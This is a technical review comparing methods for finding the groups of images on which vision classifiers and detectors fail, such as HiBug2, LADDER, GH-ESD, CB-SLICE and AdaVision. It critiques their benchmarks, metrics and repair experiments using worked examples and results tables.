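| Land | 3 of 14 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 11 | 4 of 5 |
| Water | 4 of 110 | 4 of 70 | 3 of 36 | 0 of 4 |

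All six single tags have at least 10 images. Of the 12 pairs, only "dim, small" has fewer than 10, with nine, so the program discards it. Two of the eight possible triples contain that pair, so the program never counts them. The other six triples have at least 10 images each.

Next comes the comparison with parents, here applied strictly, so that a slice goes if it does better than any one of them. "Land, large" has an error rate of 36%, which is better than the 40% for "land", so it goes. "Land, dim, large" has an error rate of 55%, but "land, dim" has 63%, so the triple goes too. HiBug2 also requires accuracy at least 20 points below the overall 96%, which leaves three slices:

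| Slice | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Land, small | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Land, dim | 16 | 10 | 63% |

PRIME's second condition would also remove "land, small", because dropping the tag "small" improves accuracy by less than 7 points. The worst group, small birds over land in dim light, isn't reported because it has only five images. Its errors count towards all three reported slices, but a developer wouldn't learn that the three conditions are worst together.

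On real data, the shortcuts made HiBug2's search about 115 times faster than brute force for combinations of three attributes and 510 times faster for four. The search takes little time compared with tagging the images.

The procedure depends on the tags being right. Chen and colleagues argue that occasional mistakes matter little because a few wrong images won't change a slice's average. This argument is less convincing for rare tags. Suppose the tagging model correctly tags all 40 waterbirds over land but also tags 10% of the 220 over water as "land". The slice grows to 62 images, more than a third of them wrong, and its expected error rate falls from 40% to about 28%. In a slice of 10 images, two or three wrong tags could determine whether the slice gets reported.

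### How HiBug2 compares with other methods

The HiBug2 paper compares its method with Domino only on descriptions of an example image of a van from an object detection task. Domino produced words such as "van" and "delivery". HiBug added "color: white". HiBug2 also described the van as undamaged and fully visible, in a sharp image with a cluttered background.

HiBug2's description is more detailed, but this is weak evidence that it finds failures better. The paper gives no score for either method, and a detailed description of a van doesn't show that the model fails on such vans. The comparison also favors HiBug2 because it tags individual images, while Domino is meant to describe what a group of images has in common.

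Rezaei and colleagues compared PRIME with Domino, using vision-language models to score how well each description fits its images, how alike those images are, and whether the description also fits other images. They report better results for PRIME. But PRIME selects images by their tags, which gives it an advantage when the test is whether the images match those tags. The scores also don't measure how many of the classifier's failures either method found.

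The repair experiment in the HiBug2 paper tests usefulness more directly. The researchers trained a classifier on five kinds of bear and collected 5,000 new pictures from the web. They set aside 250 for testing, and each method chose 500 of the rest as extra training data. They ran similar experiments on pose estimation (locating a person's joints) and object detection. The scores below, averaged over five runs, are accuracy for classification and average precision for the other two tasks.

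| Extra training data | Classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
| Random | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.655 |
| HiBug | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.673 |
| HiBug2 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.683 |

HiBug2 came first in every task. Its lead over HiBug in classification was only 0.007, or fewer than two of the 250 test images. Most of the improvement over the original classifier came from having more data, as random images gave 3.7 of the 5.9 points. Object detection provides the strongest evidence for choosing images by slice, because random images barely helped there.

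The experiment had no clustering baseline, so it doesn't show whether naming attributes first is better than clustering. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why fair comparisons are hard. First, workflows differ, so there is no obvious baseline for each component. Second, error slices have no ground truth, because different people may describe and label the same group of images differently.

The first reason makes individual steps hard to compare, but it doesn't rule out comparing end results. In the repair experiment, a cluster-first method could have chosen the 500 new images closest to its worst clusters. The second reason applies to natural failures but not to planted ones, and the HiBug paper had already used Domino's benchmark of planted failures.

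### The attribute that nobody proposed

The main objection to attribute-first methods is that they miss any failure whose attribute nobody proposes, which Chen and colleagues concede in the HiBug paper. They also expect the language model to give less relevant suggestions for uncommon tasks. To address this, they let users add or change attributes through an interface, but users then have to think of what the language model missed.

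The lists in the HiBug paper have this problem. For the lipstick task, ChatGPT proposed 20 attributes, including hair colour, nose shape, glasses and tattoos. All of them describe the person rather than the photograph, so a search using them would have had no tag for the old-looking photographs that Yu and colleagues found in the same collection, CelebA, or for Spotlight's side views and shadowed faces. HiBug reported sad and pensive faces as rare cases in the lipstick task, but "emotion" isn't among the 20 attributes, so it presumably came from another query or from a person.

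HiBug2 largely fills this gap. Its list for pose estimation includes head orientation, brightness, colour temperature, saturation and sharpness. A similar list for faces would cover side views and shadows. It might also flag old photographs indirectly, through faded colours or blur, although the developer would still have to work out what those pictures had in common.

Comparing pairs of images can also reveal attributes that the language model wouldn't have proposed from the task description alone. It works best for common features. If HiBug2 drew pairs at random from the 260 waterbirds, about 26% of them would show one bird over land and one over water, so 10 pairs would almost certainly include such a contrast. If a feature appears in one image out of 200, 50 random pairs would have only a 39% chance of including it. Even if a pair did include it, the model would still have to detect the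 difference and name it.

This is a serious limitation for rare failures, because HiBug2 doesn't use the classifier's errors to choose what it shows the model that proposes attributes. LADDER gives its language model text selected using those errors, so the model is more likely to propose an unexpected attribute, provided that the text mentions it. The language model also writes several test sentences for each attribute. LADDER averages their embeddings, uses the result to find images that lack the attribute, and checks whether the classifier does worse on them.

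Even a complete list of tags may not describe every failure. Zhang et al. object that separate tags can't capture relationships between objects. For example, the tags "bicycle", "car" and "partly hidden" don't show which object is hiding the other. Their method, GH-ESD, has a language model write whole hypotheses, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model then scores how well each object or region matches a hypothesis, and the program keeps the hypothesis if errors become more likely as the score rises. This makes relationships easier to express, but the language model still has to propose a hypothesis before the program can test it.

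It is also hard to tell how much an attribute-first method has missed. In the worked example, the reported slices contain 16 of the 27 mistakes. The other 11, all waterbirds over water, might be random or might share a feature that isn't on the list. Rezaei and colleagues say methods should be judged on coverage, the share of failures they account for, but concentrate on generalisation and descriptions. The HiBug2 paper's direct evidence on coverage is a user study in which all four participants preferred HiBug2 to HiBug.

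### Predicting slices beyond the validation set

A method can also miss a failure because the validation set has too few examples of it. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which proposes a way to search for errors in image generators, criticizes attribute-first methods in general for depending on whatever images are in the evaluation set. Some combinations of attributes are then poorly covered, and it is hard to isolate the exact cause of a failure. The HiBug paper reports, for example, that with the same attributes HiBug found 288 error slices in a validation set of 15,000 images and 49 in a set of 500.

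HiBug2 tries to predict the missing slices in two ways. The first, tag substitution, takes a known error slice and replaces one tag with the tag for the same attribute that CLIP rates as most similar. For example, if the classifier fails on waterbirds over land in dim light, the program might predict that it also fails on waterbirds over land in fog. In the second, GPT receives the lists of attributes and tags, but no information about the model being tested, and predicts which combinations will cause errors. For classification, it looks for combinations that would make one class resemble another.

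Chen and colleagues measured how much worse three models did on the predicted slices than they did overall:

| Method | Classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag substitution | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |
| GPT's predictions | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |

The paper's introduction attributes the 64.6% drop to classification models, but the results table gives it for object detection. The largest drop in classification was 18.4%.

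Both methods found combinations that were harder than average. This is useful when the validation set is small, and clustering can't do the same for images that aren't in the set. But the experiment didn't compare these combinations with randomly chosen ones. Unusual combinations may be harder in general, so it isn't clear how much of the drop reflects good prediction.

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) describes a method that writes sentences from combinations of attributes and feeds them to the classifier in place of images. This can reveal weak slices that are absent from the test images, as long as the classifier can accept text through a shared embedding.

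These methods help with missing images, but they don't solve the problem of missing attributes. Tag substitution only exchanges one listed tag for another, and HiBug2 prompts GPT to use only the given attributes and tags. The text-based method also builds its sentences from a defined set of attributes. If the age of a photograph isn't on the list, none of these methods will predict a failure on old photographs.

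## Which approach recovers failures when the answers are known

If researchers know in advance which slices a model fails on, they can check whether a method missed any of them, including slices whose attribute nobody thought to list. Several papers have run this check on both kinds of method, and those that introduce a language-model method generally report that it beats clustering. The lead is small or absent on simple planted failures such as Waterbirds, and larger on medical images and object detection. But where the lead is large, the better method also used extra text or a stronger model to process the images, so it isn't clear that the language model's proposals caused the improvement.

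### What Precision@k rewards

Most of these papers use Precision@k, usually with k set to 10. The score for each true slice is the fraction of the top ten images in its best-matching reported slice that belong to it. Suppose the true slices are waterbirds over land and landbirds over water, and a method reports three slices. The top ten images of the three reported slices include 8, 3 and 0 waterbirds over land, and 0, 1 and 5 landbirds over water. The best matches score 0.8 and 0.5, so Precision@10 is their average, 0.65.

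Taking the best match favours methods that report many slices, even worthless ones. If a true slice makes up 20% of the images, ten images picked at random score 0.2 on average. The best of n independent random slices has an average score of

(1/10) Σ (1 − F(m)ⁿ), summed over m = 0 to 9

where F(m) is the probability that ten random images include at most m from the true slice. The table gives the result for a common slice and a rare one.

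| Random slices reported | True slice is 20% of the images | True slice is 2% of the images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 102 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 3,666 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The last two rows use the slice counts of GH-ESD and HiBug2 from a comparison described below. Real slices overlap, so 3,666 of them give less of an advantage than 3,666 independent draws would, but the advantage can still be large enough to change a ranking.

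Precision@k also doesn't account for how a method describes its slices. In one test by Zhang et al., a true slice consisted of partly hidden aeroplanes whose outlines the model had drawn too large. The best match was a slice called "airplanes with custom paint jobs", which scored 0.9 even though that description would tell a developer nothing about the cause.

High scores are also easy to get on Waterbirds because its test set is balanced. If the invented test set were balanced the same way, the classifier would make about 52 mistakes on waterbirds over land and 6 or 7 on those over water. Picking ten misclassified waterbirds at random, without clustering or a language model, would therefore score about 0.89.

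### How LADDER works

LADDER, the mixed method of Ghosh and colleagues, looks for slices within one class at a time. It starts with the classifier's features, the numbers the network computes for an image just before it chooses a label. These numbers have no connection to words, so LADDER learns a translation into CLIP's embedding space. It chooses a matrix W and an offset b to minimise the average, over the training images, of

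‖WᵀΦ(x) + b − Ψ(x)‖²

where Φ(x) is the classifier's features for image x and Ψ(x) is the CLIP embedding of the same image. The translated features can then be compared with sentences.

LADDER next averages the translated features of the images the classifier got right and subtracts the average for the images it got wrong. The difference, Δ, points towards whatever the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. LADDER then searches a collection of sentences for those whose embeddings best match Δ, keeping the top 200 for ordinary photographs and the top 100 for medical images.

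A toy version needs only two numbers per embedding, one for "water" and one for "forest". Suppose correctly classified waterbirds average (0.7, 0.2) and misclassified ones (0.3, 0.6), so that Δ is (0.4, −0.4). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives each sentence's score:

| Sentence | Embedding | Match with Δ |
|---|---|---|
| "a duck in the ocean" | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.32 |
| "a bird facing the camera" | (0.4, 0.4) | 0 |
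| "a bird on a branch" | (0.1, 0.8) | −0.28 |

The ocean sentence comes first. The real data gave a similar result, where the sentences retrieved for waterbirds mentioned oceans, docks and boats. All five examples the paper prints for landbirds mention a bamboo forest.

A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then receives the retrieved sentences, described in the prompt as features present in correctly classified images and missing from misclassified ones. It also receives instructions to propose hypotheses about what the classifier is biased towards and to write five sentences to test each one. For landbirds, the hypothesized biases were towards a bamboo forest, the colour yellow, perching on a branch, perching on top of a tree, and flying.

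Finally, LADDER averages the embeddings of the five test sentences and measures how well each image's translated features match the average. Images below a threshold count as lacking the attribute. If the classifier does markedly worse on them than on the whole class, they form an error slice. In the toy example, a test embedding of (0.9, 0.1) gives a score of 0.73 for a waterbird at sea with features (0.8, 0.1), and 0.25 for one in a forest with features (0.2, 0.7). A threshold of 0.5 would put only the forest bird in the slice.

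This last check is less independent than it looks. Because the score is a sum of products, the average score of the correctly classified images minus that of the misclassified ones always equals the match between Δ and the test sentences. In the toy example, the averages are 0.65 and 0.33, and their difference is 0.32, the same number that ranked the ocean sentence first. LADDER chose its sentences because they match Δ, so test sentences that resemble them will tend to separate right from wrong answers on the same images, whether or not the attribute they name causes the errors.

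The chest X-ray results may show this effect. Ghosh and colleagues report that the classifier detects about 98% of pneumothorax cases with chest tubes and 31% of those without, when they use LADDER's scores to determine which cases have tubes. Elsewhere they report that the same type of classifier scores 60.3% on pneumothorax patients without tubes. If both figures are plain accuracies, LADDER's grouping made the gap look much larger than it was. Precision@k avoids this problem because it uses the answer key to determine which images belong to the slice.

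### LADDER against Domino and FACTS

Ghosh and colleagues compared LADDER with two cluster-first methods, Domino and FACTS, on six datasets. They tested a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on photographs and chest X-rays, and a larger network on two public mammogram collections, RSNA-Mammo and VinDr-Mammo.

| Dataset | Failure in the answer key | Type | Text that LADDER searched |
|---|---|---|---|
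| Waterbirds | Birds on the unusual background | Planted | Captions from a captioning model |
| MetaShift | Outdoor cats, indoor dogs | Planted | Captions from a captioning model |
| CelebA | Blond men | Natural | Captions from a captioning model |
| ChestX-ray14 | Pneumothorax without a chest tube | Natural | Radiologists' reports from another collection |
| RSNA-Mammo | Cancer without calcifications | Natural | Template sentences about mammograms |
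| VinDr-Mammo | Abnormalities without calcifications | Natural | Template sentences about mammograms |

Calcifications are small calcium deposits that can make a breast cancer easier to detect. The answer keys for mammograms are based on the assumption that classifiers use calcifications as a shortcut. That is plausible for VinDr-Mammo, where the ordinary classifier scored only 45.6% on abnormal cases without calcifications.

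LADDER had the highest Precision@10 in the comparison. The researchers describe its lead as largest on medical images, at 50%, but don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative improvement. The lead was therefore larger on the natural, already known failures in the medical images than on the planted ones in Waterbirds and MetaShift.

These results don't show that language models are especially good at finding natural failures. CelebA's failure is also natural, yet the researchers single out only the medical datasets. Those datasets also differ from the others in the text available. A radiologist's report on a patient with a collapsed lung often mentions the chest tube, and the retrieved sentences printed as examples mention it repeatedly. Domino and FACTS formed their slices without this text.

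LADDER had even more help on the mammograms. In earlier work, the same group had built the template sentences from about nine kinds of finding, including masses, skin thickening and calcifications, so the correct answer was already on a short list. Ghosh and colleagues criticise other methods for depending on a fixed set of attributes, but these sentences gave LADDER something close to one.

### Published scores from other papers

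Zhang et al. collected Precision@10 scores to compare with their own method, GH-ESD. They included a third collection, NICO++, which contains photographs of subjects such as mammals and plants in six contexts, including grass, water and dim light. The failures are planted by training classifiers on images in which class and context are correlated at a chosen level, here 75%, 90% or 95%. The table also includes B2T, the method that mines captions of errors, and ViG-FACTS, which adds visual grounding to FACTS to tie its results to particular parts of the image.

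| Method | Type | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ 75% | NICO++ 90% | NICO++ 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Cluster-first | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | Cluster-first | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ViG-FACTS | Cluster-first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| B2T | Caption mining | 0.92 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| LADDER | Mixed | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
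| GH-ESD | Attribute-first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, this reverses the order that Ghosh and colleagues found, because Zhang et al. copied the competing methods' scores from the original papers, which used different classifiers and settings. If LADDER came first in its own paper with 0.86 on Waterbirds, Domino and FACTS must have scored lower there, compared with 1.00 here. The different set-up therefore changed the clustering methods' scores by at least 14 points. Margins of that size between papers can't establish which family is better.

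The NICO++ scores are somewhat more informative because Zhang et al. ran LADDER themselves, and it is rare for anyone but its creators to run a method. Using the training code for FACTS, they got LADDER scores 8 to 24 points below the published FACTS results. But that code deliberately exaggerates the classifier's bias. FACTS relies on this, and LADDER wasn't designed for it.

GH-ESD leads at 75% and 95%, and ViG-FACTS leads by a point at 90%. But GH-ESD's prompts gave the language model a large hint. The NICO++ prompt lists all six contexts, and the Waterbirds prompt explains that the birds were cut out of photographs and placed on different backgrounds. The language model didn't have to discover that context mattered, so these scores mainly measure how well the method finds the right images once told what to look for. Ghosh and colleagues were more careful and kept such hints out of their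 prompts.

### Using the slices to repair the same classifier

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether better slices lead to better repairs. Their repair procedure uses LADDER's scores to guess whether each image has a hypothesized attribute. For each hypothesis, it builds a set of images balanced between those with and without the attribute, then retrains the classifier's final layer on that set, producing a separate final layer for each hypothesis. Each new image goes to the layer whose hypothesis it matches best.

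With LADDER's slices, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 62.2% to 88.9% on CelebA. A standard method that retrains the final layer using the true group labels reached 88.2% and 87.1%. LADDER did slightly better without those labels, although average accuracy on CelebA fell from 94.1% to 89.8%.

In an appendix, the researchers fed the slices from Domino and FACTS into the same procedure. LADDER's slices gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the photographs, the chest X-rays and both mammogram collections. This is better evidence than a precision score alone, because it tests whether the slices help improve the model. But the researchers designed the procedure for LADDER, and it needs enough images per slice to train a final layer.

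Zhang et al. repeated the comparison on Waterbirds and CelebA, starting from the classifiers and slices that Ghosh et al. had released. They found that slices from Domino, FACTS and their own method often had too few images for LADDER's procedure, so they used that procedure only for LADDER. For the other three methods, they retrained a single final layer on the images that best and least matched any of the slices. The table shows worst-group accuracy over ten runs, with standard deviations.

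| Source of slices | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 89.8% ± 2.2 | 82.7% ± 0.2 |
| FACTS | 88.9% ± 2.8 | 60.0% ± 1.1 |
| LADDER | 89.6% ± 1.4 | 87.8% ± 1.5 |
| GH-ESD | 90.4% ± 1.7 | 88.2% ± 0.4 |

On Waterbirds, the differences between the four results are within the variation between runs. Repair adds about 20 points with any of the methods, so LADDER's advantage in the original comparison probably came at least partly from the repair procedure. On CelebA, the two methods that use language models score about 5 points higher than Domino. FACTS scores slightly below the 62.2% that Ghosh and colleagues reported without any repair.

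The CelebA result is the best evidence so far that hypotheses written by a language model help with a failure nobody planted. It fits the finding by Yu and colleagues that blond men are widely scattered in the CLIP embedding, which makes them hard to cluster. But LADDER used several final layers and Domino only one, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

### GH-ESD and the errors of real object detectors

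An object detector must find every bicycle, car or face in a picture and draw a box around it. Zhang et al. built GH-ESD for this task because errors often have local causes. For example, a detector may miss a bicycle partly hidden behind a person but find three others in the same photograph.

The method collects hypotheses in two ways. A language model first lists likely failures from a short description of the task, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model then describes particular objects in a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses. To score a region against a hypothesis, GH-ESD asks the vision-language model whether they match and compares the strength of its preference for "yes" with that for "no":

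score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the raw numbers the model assigns to the two words before it answers. If they are 2 and 0, the score is 0.88.

The answer key, called GESD, comes from real errors. Zhang et al. ran four object detectors on more than 12,000 public photographs of everyday scenes, roads and faces, and pooled the mistakes. Three researchers studied them and defined 21 slices, such as missed baby faces and dumpsters mistaken for trucks. Another 21 slices cover segmentation, in which a model outlines the exact shape of an object. Annotators spent 1,500 hours deciding which errors belonged to which slice.

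These failures are natural, but the test is partly artificial. Zhang et al. replaced every error outside the chosen slices with the correct answer, so methods didn't face the many other mistakes a real detector makes. They also defined the slices as written hypotheses, the same form that GH-ESD produces. Some of these hypotheses, such as a dumpster that resembles a truck, are awkward to express as separate tags.

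FACTS was designed for image classification, so to include it, the researchers marked a whole photograph as wrong if it contained any error. They adapted the original HiBug to tag individual objects and ran HiBug2 with two language models.

| Method | Precision@5 | Precision@10 | Precision@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug, adapted | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
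| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The headline result depended heavily on which competing methods were included. *SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the same work, compared the method only with FACTS and the original HiBug, and reported a lead of 42 points. Adding HiBug2 cut the lead to 10 points. At k = 5, GH-ESD and HiBug2 are practically tied when both use the same language model.

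FACTS did far worse than HiBug2, but this is weak evidence about clustering in general. FACTS had to work with whole photographs, and that alone can worsen results. For faces partly hidden by objects, GH-ESD's Precision@10 fell from 0.80 to 0.60 when it scored whole images instead of regions. A method that clusters the regions themselves would be a fairer comparison.

The two versions of HiBug show that naming attributes first doesn't guarantee a good result. The original scored only 3 points more than FACTS, although its list contained many of the right answers. Its "vehicle subtype" entries included "stroller", "trailer" and "dumpster", all of which the answer key lists as objects that detectors confuse with bicycles or trucks. The problem must therefore have come later, probably when the method assigned tags to objects.

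Most of GH-ESD's lead over HiBug2 came from false positives, where a detector reports an object that isn't there. GH-ESD scored 0.64 on these and HiBug2 0.51, compared with 0.79 and 0.72 on missed objects. This supports the argument that whole sentences describe resemblance between objects better than tags do. GH-ESD still failed clearly in some cases, scoring 0.2 for strollers mistaken for bicycles, for example. On segmentation, where Zhang et al. report no competing method, it averaged 0.81 but scored zero for surfboards on land.

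### CB-SLICE

CB-SLICE is a cluster-first method whose clusters come already named. It works on classifiers that predict concepts such as "webbed feet" before predicting a label. Konforti and colleagues report that it recovers well-known biases better than existing methods on several benchmarks.

The method begins by finding which concepts affect the classifier's mistakes. For each misclassified image, it sets a concept to absent and then to present, and measures how much the final prediction changes. The score for concept i is

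Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ with i absent, ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ with i present, ŷ)

where ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept, ŷ is the original prediction and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Suppose the classifier assigns a 20% probability to "waterbird" for an image of a waterbird, partly because it assigns only a 10% probability to webbed feet. Setting webbed feet to present raises the waterbird probability to 90%, while setting them to absent lowers it to 15%. The score for webbed feet is 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 1.146, or about 0.12. If another concept could move the prediction only between 18% and 22%, its score would be about 0.001. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest average scores for each class.

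CB-SLICE then clusters the misclassified images by the classifier's confidence in those concepts. Two extra terms in the objective favor clusters whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. This separates, for example, birds whose webbed feet the classifier missed from birds without webbed feet. To name a cluster, CB-SLICE again changes one concept at a time and picks the concepts that most affect which cluster an image belongs to.

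Developers may not have time to read every cluster, so the method also ranks them. Clusters come first if their members receive the same wrong label, lie close together and are reasonably numerous.

The comparison between CB-SLICE and other methods is confounded because CB-SLICE uses the true concept labels of the validation images to form its clusters, whereas Domino needs only class labels and predictions. If the attribute behind a known bias is among the labelled concepts, CB-SLICE is given labels for the attribute it is meant to find. Success on such a test shows that the labels are useful, but not that CB-SLICE's clustering would beat Domino's if both methods had them.

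### Did the language models' proposals cause the gains?

GH-ESD provides the most direct evidence, because its components were replaced one at a time. It scored 0.62 on the object-detection benchmark using only hypotheses that the language model wrote from the task description, 0.21 using only hypotheses based on the images, and 0.73 using both. General knowledge of what confuses an object detector was therefore enough to match HiBug2 and to more than double the score of the adapted FACTS.

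The vision-language model that processes the images matters more than the language model that writes the hypotheses. On NICO++ at 95%, GH-ESD's Precision@10 was 0.67 to 0.69 with three language models. Replacing the vision-language model with SigLIP, an embedding model similar to CLIP, cut the score from 0.69 to 0.51, below the 0.62 published for FACTS. GH-ESD's lead over clustering on this test therefore came from using a stronger vision-language model.

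Results also depend on how that model gives its answer. On a subset of the benchmark, comparing the strength of "yes" and "no" gave an average precision of 0.47. Asking the same model for a number gave 0.23, and asking it to choose between "yes", "no" and "not sure" gave 0.18. An attribute-first method may therefore perform poorly because of crude tagging, even when the language model has proposed the right attribute.

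LADDER's results may be due to its use of the classifier's own features rather than to the language model. Domino embeds the original images with an outside model, so it may group them by details that the classifier ignores. None of LADDER's ablations (tests that remove or replace a component) separates the effect of the features from that of the language model. Running Domino's clustering on LADDER's translated features would separate them.

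Other results conflict on which embedding works better. PlaneSpot did well with the classifier's own embedding, but Domino did better with CLIP's. LADDER translates the classifier's embedding into CLIP's space, which might combine the advantages of both. If so, clustering could benefit from the translation too.

In one experiment, Ghosh and colleagues skipped the search based on Δ and had a vision-language model describe the correctly classified images. GPT-4o then formed its hypotheses from these descriptions. Precision@10 on photographs was about as good as before, so LADDER doesn't need the classifier's features to choose its text on photographs. It still used those features afterwards to decide which images lacked an attribute.

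Unequal numbers of slices are a less likely explanation. The examples in the LADDER paper show about five hypotheses per class, whereas the Domino experiments used 25 groups, so the best-match rule would favour Domino. In the object-detection test, GH-ESD won although it reported far fewer slices than HiBug2 (102 against 3,666). The original HiBug produced 38,639 combinations but scored only 0.31.

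The extra text in radiologists' reports probably explains much of LADDER's lead on medical images. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the reports with descriptions generated by two medical vision-language models, the results on chest X-rays got worse. Captioning photographs with GPT-4o instead of BLIP raised worst-group accuracy after repair only modestly, from 91.4% to 93.1% on Waterbirds and from 88.9% to 90.3% on CelebA. These figures come from the paper's main table. The appendix gives somewhat higher figures for GPT-4o, which also did best there.

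Language models may also recognise famous benchmarks. Ghosh and colleagues tried LADDER with four language models. All four proposed oceans and boats for waterbirds and bamboo forests for landbirds, and the three used for chest X-rays all proposed chest tubes for pneumothorax. This shows that LADDER doesn't depend on one company's model, but it can't rule out recognition, because all four models were probably trained on text about these datasets. LADDER also found the shortcut in a purpose-made dataset, the position of coloured boxes, which is better evidence because no model's training text could have described it. GESD is also too new for the language models to have memorised its answer key, although most of its photographs have been public for years.

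LADDER may leave little for its language model to infer. If every retrieved sentence about landbirds mentions bamboo, a program that counts words would find bamboo too. B2T does roughly this, and its published score on Waterbirds is higher than LADDER's (0.92 compared with 0.86). On CelebA, B2T scores 21 points lower, which suggests that interpreting the sentences helps when no single word stands out, though the two scores come from different papers. LADDER's ablations compare different language models but don't replace the model with a word count, which would measure its contribution directly.

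## Which approach finds failures when there is no answer key

Researchers had already labelled the chest tubes that LADDER recovered, but a developer with a new classifier has no such labels. The developer can still take a description that a method produced, such as "waterbirds among trees", collect new images that fit it, and count how often the classifier gets them wrong. By this measure, three methods that start from names or descriptions have beaten Domino, each in a paper by its own creators. Language models don't account for all of this advantage. The largest lead came from a tool in which people choose and refine the descriptions. A fully automatic method beat Domino by only 4 percentage points, and the third method doesn't use a language model to generate ideas.

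### Measuring errors on new images

Researchers have to measure a slice's error rate on images that the method didn't use to find the slice. Suppose a classifier makes mistakes at random on 10% of 1,000 images. Someone divides the images into 100 groups of ten and keeps the five groups with the most mistakes. On average, those five groups will have an error rate of about 32%, even though their images are no harder than the rest. On new images that belong in the same five groups, the error rate will fall back to 10%, whereas a real slice would keep most of its error rate.

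Clustering by error adds to this problem because it groups images partly by the model's mistakes. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested a slice that Domino had described as "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". The description is clear, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it. The woman and the chair probably had little to do with the original mistakes.

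Testing on new images has its own weaknesses. The images are chosen to match the slice's description, so a real failure with a misleading description will look harmless. Kim and colleagues found that the keyword "cave" was associated with mistakes on wardrobes in Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world. They interpret this as geographical bias, which a search for pictures of wardrobes in caves would presumably not test. Pictures from the web may also be harder than those in the dataset for reasons unrelated to the slice, so a fair test needs a baseline from the same source, such as the results of a search for "a photo of a banana". Finally, comparing methods by average failure rate favours short lists, because a method that reports one severe slice will beat a method that reports the same slice and nine milder ones.

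Researchers can also measure whether a description fits its images, as Rezaei and colleagues did when they compared PRIME with Domino. But their scores don't use the classifier's errors, so an accurate description of a group of images the classifier handles well would score highly on all of them.

### AdaVision against Domino

Gao and colleagues built a tool called AdaVision. A session starts with a description of a group of images, which they call a topic, for example "stop sign". AdaVision embeds the words with CLIP and retrieves the closest pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web. The vision model under test processes the pictures, and the user marks some of its answers as pass, fail or off-topic. The next search combines the words with up to three pictures that the user has already marked, preferably failures:

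q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] · q_pictures + [sin(λα) / sin α] · q_words

Here q_pictures is a randomly weighted average of the pictures' embeddings, q_words is the embedding of the description, α is the angle between the two, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the search uses only the words, and at λ = 0 only the pictures. If the first failures show stop signs in snow, later searches will return more snowy scenes, and the user can narrow the description to match. Users found that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. After every round, the program retrains small classifiers that move likely failures to the top of the results.

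AdaVision's second loop suggests new topics. It asks GPT-3, a language model, for things like unexpected places to see a banana, or conditions that would make one hard to see. It then puts the answers into another prompt, together with the topics that have produced the most failures so far. GPT-3 starts with only the category name, but later prompts also depend on the vision model's errors, so AdaVision is a mixed method after the first round. The user decides which suggestions to pursue.

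The researchers compared AdaVision with Domino on six ImageNet categories: bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles. They tested ViT-H/14, a large classifier with 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and the smaller ResNet-50. AdaVision's topics came from 20-minute sessions with ViT-H/14. One of the researchers ran the sessions for candles and wine bottles, and recruited users ran the others. Domino clustered the validation images separately for each classifier.

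Each method supplied five descriptions per category. For each description, the researchers retrieved pictures from LAION-5B and labelled the first 50 that fitted it, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen. A classifier failed if it named something that wasn't in the picture. The researchers tested two versions of Domino. One wrote descriptions by filling in templates with the language model BERT, and the other chose among captions from the image captioner OFA.

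| Source of the images | ViT-H/14 failures | ResNet-50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "a photo of" the category | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation set | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Domino's descriptions (BERT) | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino's descriptions (OFA) | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision's descriptions | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision's descriptions produced two to four times as many failures as Domino's. Gao and colleagues say Domino's rates are close to the baselines, which is reasonable for ResNet-50 but too harsh for ViT-H/14, where Domino's descriptions produced about six times as many failures as ordinary pictures of the category. The ImageNet row is a poor baseline because ImageNet gives each picture one label, so a classifier can be marked wrong for naming another object in the picture.

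Domino also had very few errors to work with. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so at a failure rate of 11.5%, ViT-H/14 made about six mistakes per category. Domino had to find five slices among them. With γ at its usual value of 10, the slices contained no errors, so the researchers raised γ to 40. AdaVision could search five billion pictures, which is a real advantage for someone choosing a tool. But the experiment can't show whether clustering would still have lost with a few hundred errors per category.

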